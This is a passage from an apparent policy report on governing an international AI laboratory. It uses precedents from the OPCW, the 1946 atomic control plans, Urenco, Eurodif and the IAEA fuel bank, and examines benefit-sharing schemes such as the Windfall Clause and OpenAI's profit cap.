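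The American government accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and of taking on roles the members had not approved, such as offering his inspectors for work in Iraq. Bustani blamed the organisation's financial problems on chronic underfunding and said some people in Washington had found him too independent. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official said it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed, according to Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*.

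In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the executive council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained. The motion needed the support of two thirds of all council members, so it failed. The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where each state had one vote. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, as the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records.

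The conference required two thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstentions did not count. The motion passed with 87% of the votes cast, although slightly fewer than half of the 98 states that voted or abstained supported it. Under the council's rule it would have failed again. The governments that abstained may have wanted to avoid offending either side, but under the conference's rule their abstentions made it easier to remove him.

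Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment cases for many international organisations. In July 2003, *Judgment No. 2232* held that the dismissal was unlawful. The conference had given only vague reasons, and Bustani had not been able to defend himself before an independent body. The judges warned that officials whom governments could dismiss at will would be exposed to political pressure. They awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for a year.

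The United States, a major funder, lost its case in one body, then took it to a second and won under an easier rule. The head of an AI laboratory who refused to release a model could be equally vulnerable. The case does not prove that the United States dictated the result, however. Most of the 48 states that voted for dismissal were American allies, but India also voted for it, and some members may have shared the American complaints about management. The tribunal did not rule on Bustani's claim that the conference had misused its authority under American pressure.

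### Which safeguards have held?

Defenders of weighted votes can reply, as Stone himself argues, that dominant states stay only in bodies they can influence. A government that can get what it wants elsewhere cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly, so international organisations informally accommodate it. When the Security Council would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States acted without its support. But a body that gives in too often can lose legitimacy, and Stone thinks the IMF has lost much of its own in developing countries by favouring American preferences.

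Copelovitch and Powers conclude that America's ability to act alone can limit what it gets from the IMF, because other members often expect it to use its own resources first.

Even if Stone is right, the bargain would be much riskier for an AI laboratory than for the IMF. A generous loan to an ally does limited harm, whereas setting aside a safety rule once might cause a catastrophe. Leading states are also most likely to demand exceptions when the stakes are highest, which for the laboratory might be when it is deciding whether to release its most dangerous system. A legal monopoly would weaken a member's threat to leave, since the member could not lawfully build advanced AI alone. But a member with half of the data centres on its territory might leave anyway and keep them.

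Some safeguards have worked. Intelsat's rule on extra votes kept the United States dependent on at least a few allies, and the promised renegotiation eventually ended its majority. The OPCW council's rule, which in effect counted abstentions as votes against, stopped the first attempt to remove Bustani. The tribunal enforced the law, but too late to keep him in office. An AI laboratory could adopt these rules and improve on them. Its treaty could let only one body dismiss the director, and only for stated reasons, and could keep the director in office until a tribunal had ruled. Members could pay several years' contributions in advance, so that nobody could threaten to stop paying just before a vote.

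Forethought also proposes physical safeguards, which nobody has tested in an organisation of this kind. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that any six founders, but no fewer, could unlock them together. These safeguards would make the voting rules harder to ignore, even for a government that hoped to use the AI to seize power.

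Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. As a fallback, it proposes that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the United States owned half, its partners could destroy the other half in protest, but they could not stop it from using its own half.

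## Can states share a dangerous capability without each acquiring it?

An exclusive laboratory would offer its members a share in advanced AI on condition that none of them built it alone. Governments have been trying to make the same kind of bargain over nuclear fuel since 1946. A few allies succeeded, but attempts to include the whole world mostly failed.

### The 1946 plan for an atomic monopoly

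In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. Its consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published that March. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own and run the dangerous parts of the industry and leave the rest to nations and companies.

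The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning either into a weapon.

| Only the authority | Nations and companies too |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology |
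| Enriching uranium by any known method | Running small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Generating power from "denatured" fuel, under light supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

The consultants did not want a monopoly over everything, because people would resent and try to evade it. But they also did not trust inspectors to supervise dangerous plants under national control. If countries could lawfully mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine's output was for. The US State Department's report argues that if only the authority could mine, any other mine would be a danger signal, whatever its owner intended. MIRI's draft treaty treats unauthorised training runs the same way.

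The authority would also do research, even on explosives. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and thought only the best-informed organisation could redraw it. This is a good argument for letting an AI laboratory advise on the limit for everyone else, since its staff would be among the first to notice that a new kind of tool had become dangerous. But this advisory role would also give the laboratory influence over what its potential competitors could do.

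The consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world because no UN guard could have defended them against the host country's army, as the US State Department's report explains in its chapter on organisation. If one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries could fall back on the plants on theirs. They would also have time to respond, because the first country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

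The list of safe activities depended heavily on denaturing, mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element to spoil it for bombs. Within weeks, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, warned the public not to expect too much of it. They estimated, in a statement the US State Department issued in April 1946, that a country could build a separation plant and undo the denaturing in one to three years, or perhaps in only months if it already had a plant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI, add that fuel cannot be made useless for weapons in the way the plan assumed.

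### Baruch's changes and the plan's failure

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also returned much of the mining and refining to private industry and wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium. As in the earlier plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

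The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months and keep the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. One problem was the order of the steps, in which the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States gave up very little and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards before deciding whether to play. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to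 its survival.

Many American officials did not much want the Baruch Plan to succeed. They valued the bomb as a defence against a Soviet invasion of Europe and expected the United States to keep its monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

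Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, though the veto made little practical difference. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could only have threatened war, and they could have done that without a vote. Members of an AI laboratory would be in the same position if one of the strongest left and began training models alone.

The lessons for AI are not all discouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that an extremely radical idea became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, since the bomb had frightened people and a terrible war had made them doubt ordinary politics. But that support soon faded. They also warn against drawing conclusions from the outcome of a single case, and list several ways in which AI would be harder to control:

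- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.
- The knowledge is already spread across many countries.
- Outsiders can detect nuclear tests more easily than they can verify AI developments.
- No AI disaster has had the effect on the public that the destruction of two cities did.
- A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but the military value of better AI has no obvious ceiling.

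Zaidi and Dafoe, however, thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than those of 1946 did, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure to centralize control of nuclear weapons on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and argues that any AI agreement should make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial controls aimed at particular dangers. Several governments later shared uranium enrichment without creating a world authority, which supports this view.

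### Why enrichment is sensitive

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs need. Typical power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards, leaving a higher share of uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine raises that share only slightly, so engineers connect thousands of them in "cascades". The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how engineers connect them and how many times the gas passes through.

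Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste takes

*P* · *V*(*x*_P) + *W* · *V*(*x*_W) − *F* · *V*(*x*_F), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the material. If the waste contains 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 SWU to make from natural uranium. It takes only 65 SWU from uranium that is already at 4%, and 18 SWU from uranium at 20%, the upper limit for British civil reactors in the UK government's *Civil nuclear fuel use* (2026). A country that has made ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about two thirds of the work of making bomb material, and at 20% it has done about nine tenths.

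Urenco, the European enrichment company, had a capacity of 16.9 million separative work units (SWU) a year at the end of 2012 (Hibbs and Rengifo, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, 2013). The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 SWU, so Urenco's plants could in principle have produced material for more than 3,000 bombs a year.

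### How three governments shared Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had a centrifuge programme in the 1960s, but only Britain had nuclear weapons. In March 1970 they signed a treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970), gave each the right to an equal stake in joint companies that would build and run the enrichment plants. It barred all three from selling centrifuge enrichment except through those companies. A government that wanted to start a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the joint companies first, and could go ahead alone only if they did not accept within four months.

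A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the arrangement, and all its decisions must be unanimous. It decides whether technology, equipment or enriched uranium may leave the three countries, where major plants may be built, what must stay secret and who may own the companies. The companies must obey its directives, but it does not manage their daily work.

The members also promised not to help any country without nuclear weapons to get them, including West Germany and the Netherlands. The joint companies were not allowed to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. After ten years any member could leave on a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection would still apply until the members agreed on replacements.

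Another clause protected each member's supply of fuel. The joint companies had to try to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if that meant building new capacity. If the companies lacked the money, a member could oblige them to fill the order by arranging the missing finance itself. A member of an AI laboratory might want a similar right to computing power, because the others could otherwise give it a vote but serve it last.

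The ownership has hardly changed. Urenco's *Governance* page lists the British and Dutch governments with a third each, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE with a third between them. Urenco has done well commercially. It had nearly 30% of the world market by 2012, and its order book stood at €27.3 billion in mid-2026, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026).

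Urenco's three founders share enrichment, but each also has the capability itself. All of them had centrifuge expertise before they signed, and each has a plant on its own soil. Germany and the Netherlands were restrained from making weapons mainly by law, inspection, their alliance and the certainty that their partners would notice. Such restraints would be much weaker between rivals, who are the states an AI laboratory most needs to include.

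In 2013 the British government, the German companies and eventually the Dutch government considered selling their shares in Urenco. The Netherlands wanted the three governments to keep the power to approve shareholders, suspend their votes and dismiss directors who put secrets at risk. Potential buyers found these terms unpalatable, according to Hibbs and Rengifo, who nevertheless judged the danger from a sale to be low because the governments controlled access to the enrichment technology whoever owned the company. An AI laboratory that raised money from private investors, as Intelsat for AGI would, could face the same conflict between raising its share price and protecting its secrets.

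### Black-box supply

Urenco's partners later found a way to let other countries use centrifuges without learning how to make them. Under this "black-box" supply, the customer runs the plant and sells its output, while the supplier makes the machines and keeps their design secret. A treaty signed in Washington in 1992 allowed Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010.

France joined under the Treaty of Cardiff, published as the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2005). The French company Areva, whose enrichment business now belongs to Orano, bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which took over Urenco's centrifuge designs and manufacturing. Four governments now supervise ETC and must all approve any transfer of its technology to other countries. Owning shares does not give anyone access to classified information, so even a half-owner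 cannot demand the centrifuge designs. Urenco and Areva could still order as many centrifuges as they certified they needed, and they continued to compete in selling enriched uranium.

Hibbs and Rengifo call these plants black boxes in principle, but found some "gray" areas in practice. American regulators needed some design information to judge whether the New Mexico plant was safe, and some of the people who assembled the machines needed design information too. ETC gave each of them a limited part of it under formal secrecy agreements. Safety inspectors at an AI laboratory would need the same kind of exception, and probably a much larger one, because nobody can tell from a model's answers alone how it was trained.

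Black-box supply has worked well, but under easy conditions. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and enrichment technology of their own, so neither needed to steal a European centrifuge to become a nuclear power. These cases are weak evidence of how well the method would hold against a government that badly wanted the technology.

In June 2026 Britain, one of Urenco's founders, asked the company to help it make reactor fuel for defence purposes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. The Almelo treaty forbids the joint companies to make such uranium for bombs, but not for submarine reactors. It bars members from using centrifuges on their own only if the purpose is commercial, so Britain could lawfully build its own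 military plant with centrifuges from ETC.

Germany, France or the Netherlands could still block the sale through their votes in ETC, but the panel expects them to let it proceed. The Dutch government told its parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. A treaty for an AI laboratory that restricted only commercial uses, or only weapons, would similarly leave members free to pursue uses that fell into neither category.

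### How Khan took the designs

The best-known leak from Urenco came from a subcontractor's employee. In May 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the plant at Almelo without proper clearance (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Security there was relaxed. The centrifuge building had a snack shop, and workers without full clearance regularly passed through the building (The Christian Science Monitor, *The spread of nuclear know-how*).

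India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the plant asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, which gave him sixteen days of unsupervised access to them. The Dutch authorities had suspected him for some time. In October 1975 FDO moved him to other work, and in December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

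The Dutch radio programme Argos (2005) quoted a finding that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. It also reported that the Dutch government had kept this from parliament since 1979. People had previously assumed he stole only outdated designs.

Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s had enough for a weapon. Khan then began ordering more parts than Pakistan needed and selling the surplus. Laufer reports that his network sent Iran more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995. It delivered 20 complete centrifuges to Libya, with parts for 200 more, and later took an order for components for another 10,000. Khan may also have supplied North Korea. Western intelligence services apparently did not notice that he had started selling. They did not stop the Libyan trade until October 2003, when they intercepted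 a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges.

None of Urenco's three governments broke its promises, yet their technology ended up in several secret weapons programmes. No member could sell it without a unanimous vote, but a translator was still able to copy it. Even with the stolen drawings and list of suppliers, Pakistan needed more than two years to enrich any uranium and roughly a decade to make enough for a bomb. That gave other governments time to respond, although they did not use it well. The American government cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then resumed close relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

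### Eurodif and Iran's share

France chose a stricter arrangement for Eurodif, a company it founded in 1973 with Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden. Eurodif's single large plant, built at Tricastin in southern France, used an older method called gaseous diffusion. The other countries put up money and could buy a share of the output, but France kept the technology and ran the plant.

Sweden soon withdrew. In 1975 Iran, then under the Shah, acquired an indirect stake of about 10% through a joint company with France, and lent a billion dollars towards the plant. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear projects and stopped its payments. It later asked for its money back, and for the uranium it thought its share entitled it to. France repaid the loan in stages under a settlement completed in 1991 but delivered no enriched uranium, although Iran remained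 a shareholder.

Eurodif kept its technology secret better than Urenco did, but it failed to reassure Iran, one of its partners. France had reasons to refuse, since Iran had broken off its side of the arrangement and the two countries were on very bad terms. But Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel. Laufer reports that Iran probably received its first centrifuge parts from Khan around 1989, while the dispute was still going on. The dispute may not be why Iran turned to Khan, because Iran had also just fought a long war with Iraq, whose government had been trying to build a bomb.

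For a small member of an AI laboratory, Eurodif is the more worrying precedent. A state could pay for a tenth of the project and receive nothing if a revolution, an election or a quarrel turned the host against it. The state might eventually get its money back, but by then other members could have had more advanced AI for years.

### Fuel centres and the bank in Kazakhstan

Between 1975 and 1977 the IAEA studied whether sharing could be made more general through regional fuel-cycle centres. Neighbouring countries would jointly own plants, mainly for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Large shared plants were expected to be cheaper than many small national ones and easier to inspect. No region built such a centre.

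The idea returned after Khan's network came to light. A group of experts appointed by the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, published *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* in 2005. They described five options, which became steadily more ambitious:

1. Governments strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and backing for suppliers.
2. The IAEA guarantees supply, perhaps with its own reserve of fuel.
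3. Countries voluntarily convert national plants to multinational ones.
4. Groups of countries build new plants that they own or manage together.
5. If nuclear power expands greatly, whole regions place their fuel cycle under joint control.

Governments went furthest with the second option. The IAEA's fuel bank in eastern Kazakhstan received its first uranium in October 2019. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett provided $150 million for it. A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for reasons other than a commercial or technical problem. The country must also accept full IAEA inspections and have no unresolved questions about its nuclear activities.

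That condition is sensible, but it excludes the countries most likely to face a political embargo. The bank also doesn't require its customers to give up enrichment. Developing countries would probably have rejected the bank if it did, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many of them already thought the treaty favoured countries with nuclear weapons.

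There are other reasons why few countries have renounced enrichment by treaty. Most can buy fuel at a reasonable price from several competing suppliers, so they have no plans to enrich uranium and little use for a promise of emergency fuel. Countries such as Brazil, which enriches its own uranium, want to protect an industry and their independence. Some governments may also want to keep the option of making a bomb. The United Arab Emirates is an exception, having given up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States in return for access to American nuclear technology.

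### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear fuel is a closer match for making advanced AI than for the finished models. Belfield points out that the supply chain for training frontier models is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The laboratory's members could restrict access to chips much as Urenco's governments restrict access to centrifuges.

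The resemblance to nuclear weapons is weaker once someone has trained a model. Oppenheimer and the other consultants recognised in 1946 that part of the American monopoly was knowledge, which could help a rival make weapons sooner. But Pakistan still had to build what was in Khan's drawings, whereas stolen model weights would be ready to use. A laboratory could not count on years of warning after a theft, so it would have to prevent the first one.

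The same difference affects the plan to spread plants among the members. If several countries held a full copy of the weights, none would gain a monopoly by seizing its copy, but each would have acquired the capability the members had meant to share. If the members spread only the chips and kept the weights encrypted, a country that seized its data centres would get computing power without the model. This arrangement is the nearest equivalent of a black-box plant, and it would work only as long as the host could not break into the machines.

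Centrifuges based on designs from the 1970s were still useful to Iran and Libya three decades later, whereas a stolen AI model might fall behind the best ones within a year. Such rapid progress would make theft less valuable, unless the thief could use the model to develop a better one, but it would also make it harder for countries to depend on a supplier. A country with a contract for reactor fuel loses little if its supplier invents a better centrifuge, while a country limited to an old AI model could fall further behind every year. A promise to supply AI would therefore have to cover future models, which nobody can describe when the treaty is signed.

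Safe use is also easier to separate from dangerous use with nuclear fuel than with AI. A reactor operator with uranium enriched to 4% cannot make a bomb without an enrichment plant, but a customer with access to a powerful general model may be able to use it to design a weapon or plan a cyberattack without seeing the weights. Training the model to refuse such requests is the closest equivalent to denaturing, but users may find ways around the refusals. The laboratory could monitor how customers used its models, which no fuel supplier can do after delivery, but governments might not want a foreign institution to read their questions.

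The laboratory would also have more power over its customers than a nuclear fuel supplier has. Reactors usually run for a year or more between refuellings, and a worried government can stockpile fuel. The laboratory could cut off remote access to a model within seconds, and customers could not stockpile answers to questions they hadn't asked yet. They also couldn't switch to a competitor, as fuel buyers can, because the laboratory would be the only supplier.

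An equivalent of the Kazakh fuel bank would need to keep a model in reserve, with chips to run it, in a country the main powers trusted. It would have to be an older model, safe enough for the members to risk losing control of it, because a copy of a model, unlike uranium from a bank, never runs out. This might keep hospitals and power grids working during a dispute, but a country that had paid for the newest model would still not have it. Forethought's divided encryption key would not help either, since any six founders could keep using the model while refusing it to the other three.

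## How would models, revenue and scientific results be shared?

Iran got its money back from Eurodif but never received enriched uranium. States that gave up their own advanced AI would run a similar risk, so they would want to know what they would get in return and whether anyone could take it away later. Benefit sharing could give them access to the laboratory's models or scientific results, or a share of its revenue.

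Benefit sharing would need to give members a reason to stay in the treaty when leaving would free them to build their own systems, and give outsiders a reason not to steal the laboratory's model weights or start a secret project. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe the outsider's choice as a secure share of the benefits or a risky attempt to win everything. A state gains less by racing when the share it is offered is more generous and believable.

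If a leading state shares technology that narrows its lead over a rival, the rival may decide that a race it had given up on is now worth entering. This is a reason to offer rivals money, medicines and finished services before anything that would help them train new models. Such an offer might satisfy a country with no realistic chance of building advanced AI, but China would be giving up much more and would probably want something closer to equal power.

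### Models

The laboratory could keep the weights on its own machines and let other countries use its models over the internet, as many AI companies already do. This is the safest way to share a powerful model, but it also makes it easiest for the laboratory to cut off a country's access.

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan offers remote access to countries in good standing. The main text describes this access as cheap, but the draft treaty gives countries only the ability to buy it, and only for models the project has chosen to open. The treaty doesn't specify how good those models must be, how much use a country can buy, or how long it must wait after the founders get a model. The project could therefore comply while selling these countries a model several generations old.

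Price would also affect who could use the models. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues estimated was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. The laboratory could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access, and lower prices would do little for them without better infrastructure.

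National versions, like those in Goldstein and Salib's plan for OpenSeek, would give governments more secure access. If the American and Chinese governments each held the weights of their own version and the chips to run it, neither could switch off the other's, though the laboratory could still withhold the next version. If the national versions ran on the laboratory's servers instead, the laboratory could withdraw them as easily as any other remote service. A government that held the weights could also strip out the safeguards or train its copy further, and every additional national version would be another set of weights to protect from theft.

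The laboratory could also publish a model's weights. This would give recipients the best guarantee of keeping access, but the laboratory could not withdraw the model if it later proved dangerous. An exclusive laboratory could rarely publish its best models, since the purpose of its monopoly is to prevent others from having advanced AI. It could more easily release tool AI, or older models after governments had raised the limit for everyone.

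### Revenue

A state could own equity in the laboratory and receive dividends, or an international fund could collect some of the laboratory's profit and spend it on development. A government can keep money it has already received, but the laboratory could stop future payments.

Hausenloy and colleagues promise MAGIC's members an equitable share but give no formula. Forethought would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population, which is specific enough to calculate the payments.

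Suppose the project makes $1 trillion a year and pays it all out, and 190 states are in good standing, with 8 billion people between them. The reserve receives $100 billion. The half that is split equally gives each state $50 billion ÷ 190, or about $263 million. The other half comes to $50 billion ÷ 8 billion, or $6.25 per person.

| Population | Equal half | Population half | Total | Per person |
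|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a small island state) | $263.2 million | $0.6 million | $263.8 million | $2,638 |
| 50 million | $263.2 million | $312.5 million | $575.7 million | $11.51 |
| 1.4 billion (about the size of India) | $263.2 million | $8.75 billion | $9.01 billion | $6.44 |

The island state would receive about 410 times as much per person as India. This would give small states a strong reason to join, which is useful because any country could host a secret data centre. But India's share would be $6.44 per person a year, which would do little for a worker who had lost a job to AI. The United States would receive $520 billion on its 52% stake, or about $1,500 per American, although it would also have provided most of the founders' investment.

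The draft treaty treats whether a country is in good standing as a major decision, so a country could lose its payments through a vote. The draft doesn't specify what would happen to that country's share. If the other recipients divided it, they would profit from the exclusion. Excluding the country of 1.4 billion people, for example, would then raise the payment to the country of 50 million by about 12%.

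The draft doesn't list dividends as a major decision. Unless the members added them to the list, the United States could use its majority to reinvest all of a year's profit, and the reserve would pay nothing that year. Forethought also promises outsiders "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but doesn't say which resources or what share would be fair.

### Low prices instead of profits

The laboratory could instead cut its prices until it only covered its costs. Its customers would then keep the $1 trillion, and the reserve would pay no dividends. A country would gain if its share of the world's purchases was larger than its share of the profit would have been, even if lower prices didn't lead anyone to use the models more.

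The country of 1.4 billion people would gain more from low prices than from dividends if it made more than 0.9% of purchases, its break-even point. It has 17.5% of the world's population, so it would pass that point if its people used the models more than about a twentieth as much as the world average. People in the island state would have to use them 21 times as much as the average, so its government would probably prefer dividends.

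The United States would lose money from lower prices unless American customers made more than about half of all purchases, so it could have a financial reason to keep prices high. It would also have the votes to set them, since pricing isn't on the draft's list of major decisions.

Lower prices would also let people use the models more. In the simplest textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per use, customers would gain $1.5 trillion when the laboratory gave up $1 trillion of profit. But this assumes the laboratory has enough chips to meet the extra demand. OpenAI (2025) said in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that it could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted and had to limit use. If chips were scarce, low prices would create a queue, and someone would have to decide who was served first. A poor country would need a guaranteed share of the computing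 power as well as a low price.

The founders could also use prices to take more than their share. If the laboratory sold them its newest models at cost and charged everyone else more, they would receive a benefit that wasn't recorded as profit, and the reserve would get nothing from the sales to founders.

### The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Company promises provide some evidence about how to share very large profits. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits larger than about 1% of the world's economic output. The money would go towards reducing inequality, helping people who had lost their jobs, or other public purposes. Their example works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

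| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $1 trillion of profit would donate $9 billion under the Windfall Clause, while Forethought's reserve would receive $100 billion. With $5 trillion of profit, the company would donate $809 billion, compared with $500 billion for the reserve. The Windfall Clause would therefore share more than the reserve only if profit exceeded about $1.9 trillion. A treaty could combine the two schemes by making the reserve's share grow with profits.

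O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make small payments well before they earn a windfall, so that they get used to paying and can't easily deny later that they agreed to pay. They also consider how a company might avoid paying. It might move profits to a subsidiary, but the clause could count the whole group's profits. If it sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. These measures depend on courts being able to enforce the contract against the company. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so the laboratory's treaty would need to name a tribunal and allow the recipients to sue.

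OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a forum post, quotes a 2023 report in *The Economist* that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

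In May 2025 the company announced that it would drop the cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many AGI companies. He also told reporters that easier access to capital would help with acquisitions (Fortune, 2025). Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has held 26% of the company in ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

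OpenAI's foundation may do better under the new terms if the company is moderately successful. But it will no longer receive everything above a limit if profits become enormous, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. By Altman's reasoning, a cap would make sense for an exclusive laboratory because it would be the one dominant effort. But OpenAI's experience shows that a company can renegotiate such a promise before it has to pay. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California took part in discussions about the new structure, and the nonprofit kept control. No comparable official would oversee an international laboratory unless its treaty created one.

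### Scientific results

CERN's founding convention of 1953 excludes work for military purposes and requires the organisation's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". Outsiders therefore benefit from its discoveries without paying for its collider. In 1993 CERN put the software behind the World Wide Web into the public domain, and no member could have withdrawn it after a dispute. An organisation that publishes its results can still withhold later ones, and readers may lack the equipment or training to use what it has released.

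The laboratory couldn't publish everything, so Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC vet its research first. Vetting is sensible for discoveries about AI itself, but it would also let the laboratory delay a useful drug or material for political or commercial reasons. A treaty could require the laboratory to publish discoveries in other fields by default and to justify each exception to an independent panel. The panel would still have to keep some biological results secret, because knowledge that helps people make medicines can also help them make weapons.

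The laboratory could also patent an invention and license others to use it. In Forethought's plan, the project would own the inventions, but a two-thirds vote could transfer the rights to a private company. Licences can expire, and the owner can refuse to renew them. International trade rules on patents, known as TRIPS, partly remedy this by letting a government authorise local production of a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS as a precedent for sharing, but it also obliges most countries to grant patents on medicines. Local production requires knowing how to make the product, so this remedy would not help if the laboratory had kept the process secret.

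### The Seabed Enterprise

Governments have already designed an international body to run an industry for everyone's benefit. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared that minerals in the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction are the common heritage of humankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there, with a mining arm called the Enterprise.

The treaty's original terms were generous to the Enterprise. Anyone who wanted to mine had to propose two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The treaty's members had to fund half of the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and guarantee the debt it took on for the other half. Mining companies had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy equivalent technology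 on the open market.

The United States and several other industrial countries objected to this arrangement. A second agreement in 1994 kept the reserved areas but removed the duties to finance the Enterprise and transfer technology to it. The Enterprise must now begin with joint ventures, which have to follow "sound commercial principles". Neither treaty defines that phrase, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026).

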